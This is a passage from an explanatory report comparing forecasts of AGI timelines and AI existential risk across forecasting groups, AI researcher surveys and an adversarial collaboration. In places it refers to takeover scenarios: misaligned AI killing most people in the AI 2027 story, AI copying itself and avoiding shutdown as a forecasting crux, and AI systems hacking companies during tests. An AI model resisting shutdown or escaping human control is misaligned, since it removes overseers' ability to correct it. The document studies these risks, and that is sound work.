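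Samotsvety gave three reasons for the change. Its members had spent more time thinking about the question, including whether they mostly heard arguments from one side. They relied less on general rules such as Laplace's law and more on imagining progress year by year, including the chance of a slowdown or a war over Taiwan. They had also used the newest AI systems a lot and seen investors' interest, such as Microsoft's talks about investing billions more in OpenAI.

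Only the last of these reasons is mainly about new evidence. The year-by-year approach also made the forecasts depend on events outside AI. The group thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely if China neither blockaded nor invaded Taiwan, which would raise the 30% forecast to about 36%.

### How much of this was a change of mind?

The September question defined AGI by how much it transforms the world. The January question used an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to identify the AI and human contestants try hard to prove they are human. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the human contestants. Those contestants must have better general knowledge than 95% of people and can consult experts.

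An AI system could pass this test in a laboratory years before it changed the economy, so some of the shift towards earlier dates may come from the new definition. The definition could also lead to later dates because, as a commenter with the username aogara pointed out, judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become economically transformative or capable of taking over the world.

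Misha Yagudin replied that forecasters were instructed to follow the spirit of the definition and ignore such edge cases. If they did, they may have imagined much the same system in both surveys. Nobody asked them both questions at the same time, so the effect of the new wording is unknown.

The panel changed too. Ten people joined the January discussion or submitted forecasts, and eight of them had forecast in September, so at least six of the eight published sets of answers must come from returning members. But three of September's forecasters did not take part, and if they were among the most sceptical, their absence alone could have raised the combined figure considerably.

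The formula made almost no difference. In January the group kept all eight forecasts. Trimming them as Lifland did in September gives 30%, 64% and 82%.

One reader asked whether the group also made one-year forecasts about AI, which would show much sooner whose judgment to trust. Yagudin said he had recorded some expectations about the next generation of language models and encouraged others to do the same, but did not plan to share his on the forum.

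### What earlier AGI does to the risk

A forecaster who expects AGI sooner will usually give a higher probability of catastrophe by a fixed date, even if they think AGI is no more dangerous than before. Samotsvety's own numbers show how much this can matter. In September it gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrived by 2070. It did not forecast the chance of AGI by 2070, but straight lines between its published figures give about 52% in September and 71% in January. With the 38% unchanged, the overall risk from AGI developed by 2070 rises by about a third:

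September 2022: 52% × 38% ≈ 20%

January 2023: 71% × 38% ≈ 27%

This is an illustration, not a forecast by the group, and it ignores the change of definition. The 38% might also have changed, because earlier AGI leaves less time to learn how to control it. A forecaster who raised the 38% to 45% would get a total of 32%.

The same revision has less effect on a forecast for 2100. If the forecast date for AGI moves from 2060 to 2040, it is before 2100 either way. The chance of AGI by 2100 rose only from 73% to 82%, and increasing the 25% forecast for takeover in the same proportion gives 28%.

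### Good Judgment's two rounds

Good Judgment's panel revised its probability of catastrophe. The table compares the medians from the solitary reviews with those after the discussion and the final update.

| Question, for 2070 | September 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 30% | 25% |
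| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
| Existential catastrophe overall | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters became more confident that dangerous systems would be possible, attractive to build and hard to align. They also became more confident that people would keep control, and less sure that losing it would be an existential catastrophe. The release of GPT-4 could easily explain the first three changes, but it doesn't obviously explain the last two.

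A few people could have caused some of these changes. In the first round, nine of the 21 superforecasters already put disempowerment at 5% or less, so the median for those 21 would have fallen to 5% if two others had lowered their answers to 5%. The increase in overall risk required more people to change their answers. At most six of the 21 had given 1% or more, so at least five others would have had to raise their answers to bring the median up to 1%. Newcomers with higher estimates could have had the same effect.

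The overall answer tripled even though the product of the medians for the six premises fell by a factor of four. New participants may have given higher overall estimates without working through the premises. Rounding may also explain the mismatch, since every final median is a whole percentage, whereas some first-round answers were tiny fractions of 1%. If the platform accepted only whole numbers, someone who believed 0.3% would have had to choose between 0% and 1%.

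The final figures are only medians, so they don't show whether the superforecasters' estimates converged. Estimates in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament largely did not. The questions about AGI have no first-round figures because the reviewers who worked alone had not answered them.

### Lifland's later forecasts

Lifland now works at the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Kokotajlo. Researchers there publish individual forecasts, which may differ and are not Samotsvety forecasts. Lifland has kept a record of his median date for AGI, the date by which he thinks it is 50% likely to have arrived.

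| When he made the forecast | Median | Reason he gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Suspected that people drawn to AI safety expected AI too soon |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Had badly underestimated progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably GPT-4 and faster progress than he had expected |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly spending time with people who expected AGI sooner |
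| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from a forecasting model, and high scores on a test of AI research skills |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Later versions of that model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |

The first entry is for transformative AI. More recent entries use a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must match or beat the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. The reason given for the mid-2024 entry is a candid example of how forecasters' opinions can spread through their social circles.

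Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. Someone who has taken full account of the evidence should not be able to predict which way their next revision will go, because they could make that revision now. Each uneventful year should push the median later, since it rules out some of the early dates. Five moves in the other direction suggest that he reacted too slowly to the evidence, although AI progress may have surprised him several times.

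In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and rapidly improve themselves. In the ending its authors thought more likely, misaligned systems kill almost everyone in 2030. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland explained that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication, but the authors still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

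When *AI 2027* was published, Lifland's own median was 2031. This is compatible with the scenario's date, because 2027 can be the most likely single year even if most of the probability lies in later years. *AI 2027* does not give a probability of catastrophe. Lifland said the authors had to choose specific details that they thought unlikely, such as the exact goals of the AI systems.

### The revisions of 2026

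Lifland's dates began to move earlier again in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported in April that his median for an "automated coder" had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. His median for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier, to around mid-2033.

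The main evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, where length is the time the tasks take skilled people. Lifland had thought this length was doubling every 5.5 months, but he lowered his estimate to 4.5 months after METR revised its method and tested newer models.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to forecast the automated coder, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers. The simplest version of the second method assumes that the extra speed grows exponentially. If AI makes programmers u times as fast today, and U times as fast when the automated coder arrives, the wait is

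doubling time × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's central guesses were that AI already doubled programmers' speed, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that the automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The extra speed would then have to grow 19-fold, which takes 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and leads to May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. But people may overestimate how much AI helps them, and Kokotajlo partly deferred to colleagues who thought the growth was slower.

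The AI Futures Project also changed what its forecasts assume. It had been unclear whether the earlier forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some authors had assumed they did not. From August, every forecast assumed that AI would advance as fast as technically possible. Comparing dates from before and after this change therefore raises a problem similar to the one with Samotsvety's two definitions.

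Lifland's own forecast for the automated coder was still later than his model's, partly to allow for mistakes in the model. He had made the same kind of adjustment in 2025, when he forecast 2030 for a slightly more demanding milestone and the model's date was December 2028. By August 2026 he thought 2030 had been the better forecast. He had worked closely with Kokotajlo, but the gap between their dates for AGI had not closed. When a reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* pointed this out, a reply accepted that it was "somewhat concerning".

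The largest revision came in November, after METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for eleven weeks. The researchers estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which matches 2 to the power of 0.8. In August, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

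All the authors now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. With AI this capable, an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as saying that his own median for this milestone had moved from about 2030 to 2027. The authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

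Their different methods gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher. Several of the methods rely on Anthropic's own data or on METR's estimate, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Outsiders also cannot fully check METR's estimate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors.

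Evidence from other companies points to slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than forecasts based on tests suggest. He found that the length of task AI could reliably complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* had projected. Naam used little data from Anthropic, so his findings do not directly contradict METR's result, but they are a reason to doubt that METR's result applies to the whole industry.

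Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought many forecasters were late in reacting to what AI companies had been saying for months, which fits the earlier pattern in Lifland's dates.

Lifland said he was very worried that humanity might no longer control its future within three to twelve months, but he did not give a probability. Earlier dates alone could raise his 2022 estimate of a takeover by 2100 from 35% to at most 44%, because he had already given the technology an 80% chance of arriving. To go higher, he would have to become more pessimistic about another step, such as how hard alignment is or whether people could recover from the first failures.

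## How do the numbers compare with those of AI researchers and safety specialists?

In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25%, the same as Samotsvety's estimate for a misaligned takeover more than three years earlier. The estimates from Good Judgment's superforecasters are closer to those of other superforecasters and of a panel of AI experts who forecast regularly. The typical AI researcher's estimate falls between those of the two teams. The groups answered different questions, so some of their differences are smaller than the raw numbers suggest and others are larger.

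### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most direct comparison of superforecasters with specialists is the XPT, which ran from June to October 2022 and had 59 questions. Its participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, nuclear war, biology or existential risk in general. In the first of four stages, everyone forecast alone. In the second, superforecasters and experts discussed the questions in separate groups. In the third, the organisers merged these groups into mixed teams, and in the fourth, each team read another team's arguments.

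Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the other superforecasters and experts would answer. They also gave prizes for good written explanations of their forecasts.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The question defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The medians were 2.13% and 12% for a disaster in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill that many people, at 4%, but less likely to cause extinction.

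Dividing each group's median forecast for extinction by its median forecast for AI killing a tenth of humanity gives 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the AI experts. Ratios of medians are rough, but these suggest that the groups had similar views on how likely such a disaster was to end in extinction. They disagreed mostly about whether the disaster would happen.

Many participants thought that killing nearly everyone would be extremely hard. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted peoples alone number about ten thousand, twice the threshold. An AI system would have to hunt down people who were no threat to it. A takeover wouldn't require killing nearly everyone, so someone could accept this argument and still agree with Samotsvety's 25%.

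Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. In the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 0.088%. This would be a reason to trust the low estimates if people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at predicting events. But superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, perhaps because they belong to a small community that often discusses forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 shorter-term questions that resolved by mid-2025.

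### Four months of argument

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in their discussions, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

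Participants' accounts suggest this was not a very good test of whether argument can work. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. Teammates often took more than a week to reply, and by then the participant had forgotten the details. The team had a dozen members, most of them using anonymous usernames. Another participant doubted that written comments could handle such complex subjects and had wanted to set up calls.

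Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the discussion produced little after the first couple of weeks. He would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability, but the organisers encouraged participants to spread their attention over many questions. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

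After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070, using nearly the same definition of AGI as Beckstead. The median superforecaster then gave human extinction a 1% chance by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The 23 AI experts who answered gave 6% and 7%.

During the tournament, the people who answered this survey had put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% (superforecasters) and 2% (AI experts). The superforecasters' estimate was more than four times as high when the question assumed AGI, but some or all of the increase may come from the wording. The new question didn't specify that AI had to cause the extinction, and the median superforecaster in the tournament had already given extinction from any cause a 1% chance by 2100.

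The superforecasters thought AI risk was important despite their low numbers. When the organisers asked how to spend an additional $10,000 on preventing existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

### AI researchers

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that polls people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its latest report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, lists earlier surveys with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The report came out in September 2026, but its 1,580 respondents answered in December 2024.

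*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked one group of respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Other respondents saw different versions of the question, including one that set a deadline of 100 years and another that counted only catastrophes that happen because humans can't control advanced AI.

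The median probability was 10% for the version that specified a loss of control and 5% for the others, a difference that AI Impacts' *FAQ* also covers. A loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than the catastrophe in general. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but mentioning a specific way for things to go wrong probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

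In 2023, 68% of the researchers thought that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Still, 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

By December 2024, the median answer to the general question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the new results. The median doubled in a year, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% as soon as slightly more than half of them answer 10% or more. Across three versions of the question, 51% did so in 2024. 26% gave at least 25%, so Samotsvety's figure would not be unusual among AI researchers.

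The question behind these results covers both human extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose their power, so the median for extinction alone would probably be lower. People sometimes describe the results as the chance that AI kills everyone. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, said in an interview for TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median researcher sees something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all".

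Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that merely asking such a question promotes the idea that AI could end humanity. Evidence suggests that wording also has a large effect on the answers. In a survey of the public connected with the XPT, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when people answered in odds and saw examples of very unlikely events. Researchers who work with probability should be less susceptible, but nobody seems to have run the same experiment on them. Wording does affect their answers on other subjects. In the 2024 survey, they expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2042, but not to be able to fully automate every occupation until 2098.

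The survey's respondents may also be unrepresentative. The researchers emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, about 10%. People who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a long survey about it. On the other hand, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences the project samples from.

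Researchers can also give extinction a substantial probability and still worry more about other risks. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought AI-assisted misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with the wrong goals.

Two smaller surveys are more recent. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and that more than four in ten gave an AI catastrophe this century at least a 10% chance. That share is slightly smaller than in December 2024, even though AI companies had begun to disclose in July 2026 that their systems had hacked real companies during tests. The poll is weak evidence that researchers have become less worried,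 because it had few respondents and "AI catastrophe" is vague, but it gives no sign that they have become much more worried.

In November, the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts whether AI would cause extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes three camps. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology gave probabilities of 60% to 80%, others thought the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and a third group thought too little is known to give a number. Most surveys leave this last group out of the median because it gives no number to include.

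### Safety specialists

The 59 safety leaders were attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small event for people who lead work on existential risk. Their mean estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 34.1%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. The full range was 5% to 95%, nearly as wide as in Samotsvety's group of eleven. Nine people gave 70% or more.

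The question did not specify AI as the cause. One respondent thought extinction would be fairly hard to cause and attributed most of the risk to indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they did not think would necessarily be bad. Some respondents excluded futures in which human values still shaped what happened. The 25% therefore covers several different fears. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted their field to put more resources into the danger of people using AI to seize power.

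Unsurprisingly, people who have chosen to work on existential risk think it is high. A critic of the survey also pointed out that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, and guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about the subject. The numbers include only answers that respondents agreed to make public.

Safety specialists also gave high estimates in an earlier poll. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, which describes that poll, found the estimates notably higher than Carlsmith's and Toby Ord's. Self-selected audiences can give even higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before an event on AI risk at Harvard University, the median audience member put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment between 40% and 60%. The organisers had adapted the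 question that gave a median of 5% among AI researchers in 2023, but had added the condition that AI development continued unimpeded.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public in successive waves. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP asked its members about the same event as in the XPT, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. This time they answered separately for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

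The median expert gave this catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

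The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid. AI accounted for about two-thirds of the typical expert's total risk estimate in that scenario, and about 30% if progress is slow.

Despite four years of advances in AI, the median LEAP expert gave 10% even assuming rapid progress, lower than the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022 without that assumption. The difference probably reflects who took part. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters.

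The superforecasters in LEAP were more worried than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. Both experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of coming by 2035 and a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. For the experts, this implies about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031.

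Other specialists think catastrophe could come much sooner. In *Prioritization of Risks* (2026), a study conducted in late 2025, 272 AI experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses would count as catastrophic. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be above 85%. The risks surely overlap, but these answers are still hard to reconcile with the 16% from LEAP. Forecasting risks one at a time may lead people to overestimate each one.

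The experts in LEAP also forecast some less direct dangers. They gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. They expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, and to $70 billion if it is rapid. If progress is rapid, they saw about a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040.

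### Comparing like with like

The table groups the main estimates by type of question. All are medians except Samotsvety's, which combine individual forecasts by the geometric mean of odds.

| Source | Date | People | Event | Deadline | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | September 2022 | 11 | Misaligned AI takeover | 2100 | No other catastrophe before APS systems exist | 25% |
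| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | None | 25% |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | 1,321 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | None | 5% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Some of 1,580 | The same | None | None | 10% |
| Good Judgment | May 2023 | 21 reviewers and an unstated number of others | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | None | 1% |
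| Samotsvety | September 2022 | 11 | Existential catastrophe from AI | None | AGI by 2070 | 38% |
| Good Judgment | May 2023 | Not given | Existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI | 2200 | AGI by 2070 | 6% |
| XPT AI experts, follow-up survey | 2022 | 23 | Human extinction | 2200 | AGI by 2070 | 7% |
| XPT superforecasters, follow-up survey | 2022 | 78 | Human extinction | 2200 | AGI by 2070 | 3% |
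| XPT AI experts | October 2022 | Some of 89 experts | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | None | 3% |
| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | 80 | The same | 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts | October 2022 | Some of 89 experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | None | 12% |
| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | 80 | The same | 2100 | None | 2.13% |
| LEAP experts | May to June 2026 | Not given | The same | 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 10% |
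| LEAP experts | May to June 2026 | Not given | The same | 2100 | Slow AI progress by 2030 | 2% |

The two teams' most comparable estimates are 38% and 6%, rather than 25% and 1%, since both assume AGI by 2070. The XPT's follow-up survey made the same assumption, and its estimates were 3% from superforecasters and 7% from AI experts. Good Judgment's 6% falls between these, but the XPT survey asked only about extinction. Including permanent disempowerment would raise both XPT figures, so Good Judgment's panel was probably closer to the XPT's superforecasters than to its AI experts.

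Like Good Judgment's 6%, the LEAP experts' 10% assumes very capable AI. It also assumes that this AI arrives by 2030, which probably makes it more dangerous because there is less time to prepare. Allowing for that, the two figures are close. Without any assumption about AGI, Good Judgment's medians imply a total risk of between 2.4% and 3.6%. The LEAP experts' figures also imply 3.6% if rapid progress has a 20% chance and slow progress 80%. The two groups forecast different events, but no other group of experts gives figures so close to Good Judgment's.

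The AI researchers' question is most like Samotsvety's broader one, because both cover every kind of existential catastrophe from AI and neither has a deadline. Samotsvety's answers imply an overall risk of 12% to 28% from AGI developed by 2070. The researchers' median of 10% is just below this range, but their mean of 18.3% is inside it. How close the two groups seem therefore depends on whether one uses the median or the mean of the 1,580 researchers' answers, which vary widely.

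Comparing Samotsvety with the XPT is harder. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary compared Samotsvety's 25% with the XPT superforecasters' 2.13% and asked how much the discrepancy should reduce trust in Samotsvety's forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. The reply was that the questions were hard to compare directly, but that such a large gap suggested a real disagreement.

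One way to narrow the difference in definitions is to estimate how often a takeover would lead to extinction. Ryan Greenblatt, who researches AI safety, puts this at around 25%, counting extinctions within 300 years of the takeover. Applied to Samotsvety's forecast, his figure gives

25% × 25% ≈ 6%

This is about twice the XPT AI experts' 3% and 16 times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The original 25% was 66 times the superforecasters' figure, so the difference between takeover and extinction could account for a large part of the gap. The remaining disagreement is still big, even allowing for the longer deadline.

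Samotsvety's estimate is the closest to that of the safety leaders. Both are 25%, but this is partly a coincidence, because the leaders counted every cause of extinction and had seen another three years of progress in AI. The leaders also expected AGI much sooner, and all of them thought it at least 50% likely by 2045. Most must therefore have been nearly certain of it by 2100, so their estimate of the risk if AGI arrives can't be far above 25%. Samotsvety's answers implied a 31% chance of takeover if TAI arrives. In 2022 the group was less sure than the leaders are now that such AI would arrive, but at least as worried about what would happen if it did.

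The team's forecast is close to the safety leaders' because of the members who were already highly engaged in effective altruism when they joined. The other five gave a misaligned takeover a 14% chance, which is closer to the AI researchers' median of 10%.

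## Why do skilled forecasters disagree so widely?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people to work out why they disagreed about AI. At the start, the worried half gave a median 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical half gave 0.1%. Eight weeks later the figures were 20% and 0.12%. By then each side could explain the other's arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding is probably not the main reason for the gap. Who takes part and how questions are asked explain some of it. More seems to come from what people assume before looking at any evidence about AI, such as how quickly the world usually changes.

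### Who takes part

Samotsvety's tilt towards effective altruism does not seem to explain its whole gap with Good Judgment's superforecasters. The five Samotsvety members who were less engaged in EA put the chance of a takeover at 14%. That is lower than the full group's 25% but still far above most superforecasters' estimates, even allowing for Samotsvety's later deadline and broader question.

Five people are too few to show that EA made any difference. The eleven forecasts were so far apart that five chosen at random would differ from the other six by this much about one time in five. This is a rough calculation from the published range, and it assumes that the logarithms of the odds follow a bell curve. The five had also chosen to join the group, so they were not outsiders.

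Selection may also have lowered the superforecasters' estimates. They earned their title on questions that usually closed within a year, and expecting little to change over a year is often right. Forecasters who did well by expecting little change may do the same on questions about 2070, where it could mislead them. But some forecasters with excellent records are less sceptical, including several members of Samotsvety.

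### Knowing the arguments

After the XPT, some readers suspected that the superforecasters didn't know the case for worrying about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who thought many participants "hadn't really encountered arguments about AI extinction before". McCluskey, who took part, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

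Good Judgment's 21 reviewers had all studied Carlsmith's report, yet their median estimate was only 0.3%, and the AI experts among them were no more worried than the rest. This is good evidence against ignorance as the main explanation for the disagreement, since careful reading should then have raised the estimates. However, reading a report on one's own is different from questioning people who believe it.

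### Eight weeks with the other side

The 2023 project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics who had put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT and had explained their reasons well. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists.

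The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them, and others came from a wider search. Several had strong public forecasting records. The organisers chose people for disagreeing, so we can't infer from the size of the gap how much forecasters disagree in general, but it is informative that the gap changed so little.

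The organisers counted an event as an existential catastrophe only if humanity went extinct, or collapsed so badly that for a million years the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive would not count, so the concerned group's 20% covers a much narrower event than Samotsvety's 25%.

The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century*, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from organisations including DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

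| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

Even at the end, the least worried person in the concerned group gave a higher estimate than the most worried sceptic. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, which they had not learned from the sceptics. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another had moved some probability from extinction to takeover.

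The two sides also forecast the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, so they were not just disagreeing about whether a few people would survive in remote places.

At the end, everyone listed the best arguments for each side. Both groups described the sceptical case in much the same way: many things would have to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical, and people would probably bring dangerous systems under control. The sceptics also described most of the concerned case well, but they left out the argument that survival requires many things to go right, as a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out. The sceptics put more emphasis than the concerned group did on the argument that even a small chance of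 disaster justifies great caution.

Listing someone's arguments accurately doesn't prove that you understand why they find them convincing. Some participants complained that the other side still misunderstood them, and three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics. But participants could hardly have produced such accurate lists if they had missed the point entirely.

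Many adversarial collaborations end without agreement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed said their project had led someone to change their beliefs, 24% said it had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could at least run experiments together, whereas forecasters cannot run experiments on events in 2100.

### What would change their minds?

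Perhaps the two groups expected different things from AI over the next few years and would agree once they saw what happened. To test this, the participants and organisers of the 2023 project came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", meaning nearer events that would change people's forecasts for 2100. They turned the best into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour each. For most of these, participants estimated how likely an event was by 2030 and the risk of existential catastrophe if it happened.

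The table gives median answers to some of them. For comparison, the groups' starting estimates were 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| AI kills large numbers of people in one event, then more in a second | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |
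| Two of the US, China, the EU and Russia are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |

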